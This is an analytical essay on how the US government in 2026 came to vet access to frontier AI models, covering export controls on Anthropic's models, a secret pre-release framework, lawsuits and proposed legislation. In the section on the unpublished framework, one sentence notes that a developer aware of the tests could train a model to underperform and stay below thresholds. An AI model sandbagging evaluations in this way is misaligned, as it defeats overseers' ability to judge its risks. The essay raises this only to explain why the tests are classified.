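OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but started with around 20 approved companies instead. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". It argues that the action against Anthropic works as an implicit threat to every later model. That is hard to prove, because OpenAI was already discussing its plans with officials, but a company about to launch a model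 could hardly have ignored what had happened to Anthropic.

On 14 July the government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that Trump had also ordered in June. Its official job is to collect reports of software flaws, stop different teams from scanning the same code and get the worst flaws repaired first. The launch announcement did not mention approving any company's customers (White House, 2026). Later that week, however, CNBC cited two people who said the government would now have to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. A White House official replied that participation was voluntary and that companies still decided when and how widely to release a model, Quartz reported.

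Government records support CNBC's main claim. Officials later listed 30 documents they refused to release, 28 of which are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access. They date from 25 June to 17 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity office, so the vetting seems to run through that office rather than Gold Eagle. Participation may be voluntary, as the White House says, but a company that submits a customer list and waits to hear which customers the government has cleared is in effect seeking government approval.

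The government has cited a specific law for only one of these steps.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump orders voluntary testing and early access | The president's general powers; no specific statute |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for foreign use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The Export Control Reform Act and its regulations |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 | None cited; OpenAI agreed to a request |
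| 14 July | Gold Eagle begins | "Existing authorities", which the White House did not name |
| By early August | Officials complete the voluntary framework | Not disclosed |

Gold Eagle also depends on a 2015 law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about security threats. That protection lapsed for about six weeks in 2025 and, when Gold Eagle began, was due to expire again at the end of September. A senior official acknowledged that without the protection the effort would be "fundamentally challenged", according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026).

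### Was the June order legal?

Commerce sent Anthropic a confidential letter under a procedure that lets it control one company's exports immediately, without first making a public rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two provisions in the letter. One is a part of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology. The other is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The letter nevertheless covered all foreign nationals, and Commerce did not explain in it which military-intelligence uses it had in mind.

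It is also doubtful that letting someone use a model counts as an export. The regulations treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But someone who sends Fable 5 a question never sees its weights or code, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service that these rules do not cover.

Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay answers this by comparing a model with ordinary software. Giving a foreigner a program's source code can count as an export, but giving them the compiled version does not, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing compiled software a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make sharing a model's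 answers one.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, gave the government more credit. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he called its legal framework plausible on its face, because the regulations also cover information needed to develop or use controlled items. Some of Fable 5's answers about cyberattacks might count as such information, but the letter restricted the models themselves, not particular answers. Rozenshtein also thought it far from clear that remote use is an export. He pointed out that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

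No court has ruled on the question. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. Legion is American, but some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada, and it called the harm to its business "existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued, among other things, that the government needs clear permission from Congress for a decision this important. The Supreme Court had used that principle in February to strike down Trump's emergency tariffs. Legion's law firm said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the company dropped the case after access returned.

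The next challenger may face the same problem, because an emergency order can end before a judge considers it. Developers also have reason not to sue officials whose goodwill they need for their next release. Anthropic stayed out of Legion's case and thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts decisions made under it from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. Challengers can still make narrower claims, such as that Commerce acted entirely outside its powers.

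### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official announced that the voluntary framework was complete but would not describe it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026). On 4 August officials went through the finished framework with those companies and others, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish it "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

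Some of the framework's contents have leaked. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, though a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. During the review, they would keep it in a secure environment and limit their own employees' access. The access limit could be a useful check on internal use, which most other rules barely address, but outsiders cannot tell how strict it is.

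The government has a reasonable case for classifying the tests. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold, and the questions might reveal which American systems the NSA considers vulnerable. The case for classifying the procedure is weaker, because an attacker gains little from knowing how a hospital applies to become a trusted partner or which official makes the decision.

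Protect Democracy, a non-profit that monitors abuses of government power, has asked only to see the procedure. On 7 August it requested the framework's text, the names of the participants, the terms of Gold Eagle and the legal authority for both programmes. It sued four agencies on 1 September after they produced nothing. A week later, more than two dozen groups from the left and right also urged the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

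On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 60 pages it had found, seven of which are the framework itself. According to Bot Mutiny, the government said that disclosure could gravely damage national security, and that some of the records contained confidential business information or private advice to the president. The only document it cited as evidence of the programmes' legal basis was an unpublished draft of an executive order from May.

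The national-security exemption applies only to properly classified information, but in August an official described the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the framework may refer to the secret tests. Either could justify redacting a few passages, but it is hard to believe that none of the seven pages is safe to publish. The exemption for internal advice is also hard to apply to rules that officials have already discussed with companies. No court appears to have ruled on the refusal.

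### Who is left guessing?

Smaller developers complain that a few dominant companies are helping to write the rules. The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, so their developers don't have to go through a review. But some of these developers told Nolan that this could hurt them, because customers may prefer closed models that look government-approved. Others don't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. The framework also doesn't cover the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most.

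Customers have a similar problem, because a company left off a partner list cannot know why officials excluded it or whether a competitor got in. Protect Democracy adds that independent and open-source programmers seem to have no way to become trusted partners. Outside testers can't tell whether the government already checks for the dangers they are studying, so they may duplicate its work or miss something it also misses.

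America's allies are no better informed. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was still unclear whether the framework prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. RUSI, the British defence institute, complained more broadly in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that decisions about access were moving out of open politics.

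### The case for a public gatekeeper

Supporters of a government role include some of the people it would constrain. Days before the June order, Amodei wrote that the government "should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a model if outside assessment finds the risks unacceptable. He also wanted protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

Governments are accountable in ways that companies are not. Legislators can question officials and voters can replace them, while a hospital that Anthropic turns down has no recourse except to ask again. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier models so that people can see and question its decisions. Her argument counts against the current arrangement, because keeping the rules secret removes most of the government's advantage in accountability.

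Governments also know things about customers that a developer cannot, because intelligence agencies are better placed than a company's sales staff to spot a customer that works for a foreign state. In June, officials suspected a South Korean company with access to Mythos of having ties to China, though the public cannot check whether they were right.

A single rule for all developers would prevent a careful company from losing customers to a careless one. Martijn Rasser, of the technology policy group Special Competitive Studies Project, made this part of his case for a public review agency. He argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) that the same process should apply to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and every other developer whose models raise comparable concerns. So far the government has treated developers differently. It put export controls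 on Anthropic's models, made a request to OpenAI, and in June reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

### The case against

Favouritism is the most serious worry. The Center for American Progress points out that the White House could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. It could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Both cases are hypothetical, and no public evidence shows that politics has decided anyone's place on a partner list. But the Pentagon was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order. Because the lists are secret, an excluded company could not find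 out whether politics was the reason.

Government review also makes defenders wait. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. If the government uses its full 30 days before trusted partners get a model, they lose between a seventh and a quarter of that lead. Rasser replies that a review can run alongside the developer's own testing, adding little delay. This is harder if developers must submit models that are almost ready to launch, as they were reportedly told to do.

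Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, expects the result to be more burdensome than anything under President Biden and called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, had defended the June order as a last resort, but after Kimi K3 appeared in July he worried about restrictions and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race."

Foreign users can lose access overnight. The June order cut off Britain's AISI while it was testing the two models, interrupting work that could have made them safer. Commerce kept the power to withdraw access again even after lifting the controls, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) warned that businesses abroad might lose AI tools their operations depend on. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, doubts that Washington meant the order as a weapon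 against Europe and thinks it may have reflected a legitimate security concern. That is probably right, but a European bank still has to plan for another shutdown.

Unpredictable access may also push customers towards Chinese open-weight models, which American officials cannot switch off. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace expects these models to be an attractive back-up for some uses, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). He also says no country is close enough to the United States in chips and data centres to make the administration hesitate. These points are compatible, because a bank can keep a Chinese model in reserve while still using an American one.

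The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises two practical problems. A voluntary scheme does not cover developers that decline to join, and a successful one gathers sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems, making those systems a target for spies.

### What Congress could change

By the start of December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government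 evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

| Arrangement | Who decides | On what evidence | What appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA's director decides which models are covered; officials and developers choose partners | Classified tests | The order creates no right to sue |
| June export order | The Commerce Department | Mainly a confidential report from Amazon | Narrow claims in court |
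| FRONTIER Act | A regulator in Commerce | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Ordinary court review, unless the bill provides otherwise |
| MONITOR Act | A regulator in Commerce | Evaluations before release | Ordinary court review, unless the bill provides otherwise |
| SAFE AI Act | A regulator in Commerce | Evaluations, including by officials inside companies | Ordinary court review, unless the bill provides otherwise |
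| Rasser's proposal | An independent agency | An independently validated finding, set out in writing | Court review; orders lapse if the agency misses its deadlines |

The MONITOR Act differs most from current practice because a developer would need government approval before releasing a model, whereas today it can release one unless the government intervenes. Requiring approval would stop a dangerous model before anyone could misuse it, but it would also give a slow or hostile regulator much more power. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would have the best chance of learning about models that a company uses only internally.

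All three proposals would put the regulator in the department that issued the June order, so it matters how well they protect it from political pressure. The commerce secretary can dismiss the head of CAISI, the department's existing testing body, at any time. Rasser would give the new agency's leaders fixed terms and protect its budget. CAISI has only about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. One estimate is that equipping it properly would cost $84 million a year.

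Under Rasser's plan, a narrow jailbreak would call for a patch and closer monitoring, and only an acute threat would justify an emergency order. The agency would have 72 hours to check an urgent claim and 30 days to publish a full decision. In the case of Amazon's report, 72 hours would probably have been enough to discover that weaker models could do the same. But the deadlines help only if the first check is competent. If the agency had got it wrong, a temporary restriction could have lasted up to 30 days, longer than the actual shutdown.

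Court review has a similar weakness, because even a successful appeal may come too late for a model that its developer expects to replace within months. The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress should also be able to override a restriction. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, likewise wants lawmakers to settle who may shut a model down. But the three proposals are mainly about whether a developer may release a model, and they leave open which hospitals and banks should get it first.

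A published law sets out the EU's powers over AI models, but those powers do not include choosing a developer's customers. The EU's planned blueprint for access will not bind developers either. In China, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have released the weights of some of their strongest models, so no one decides who gets access to them.
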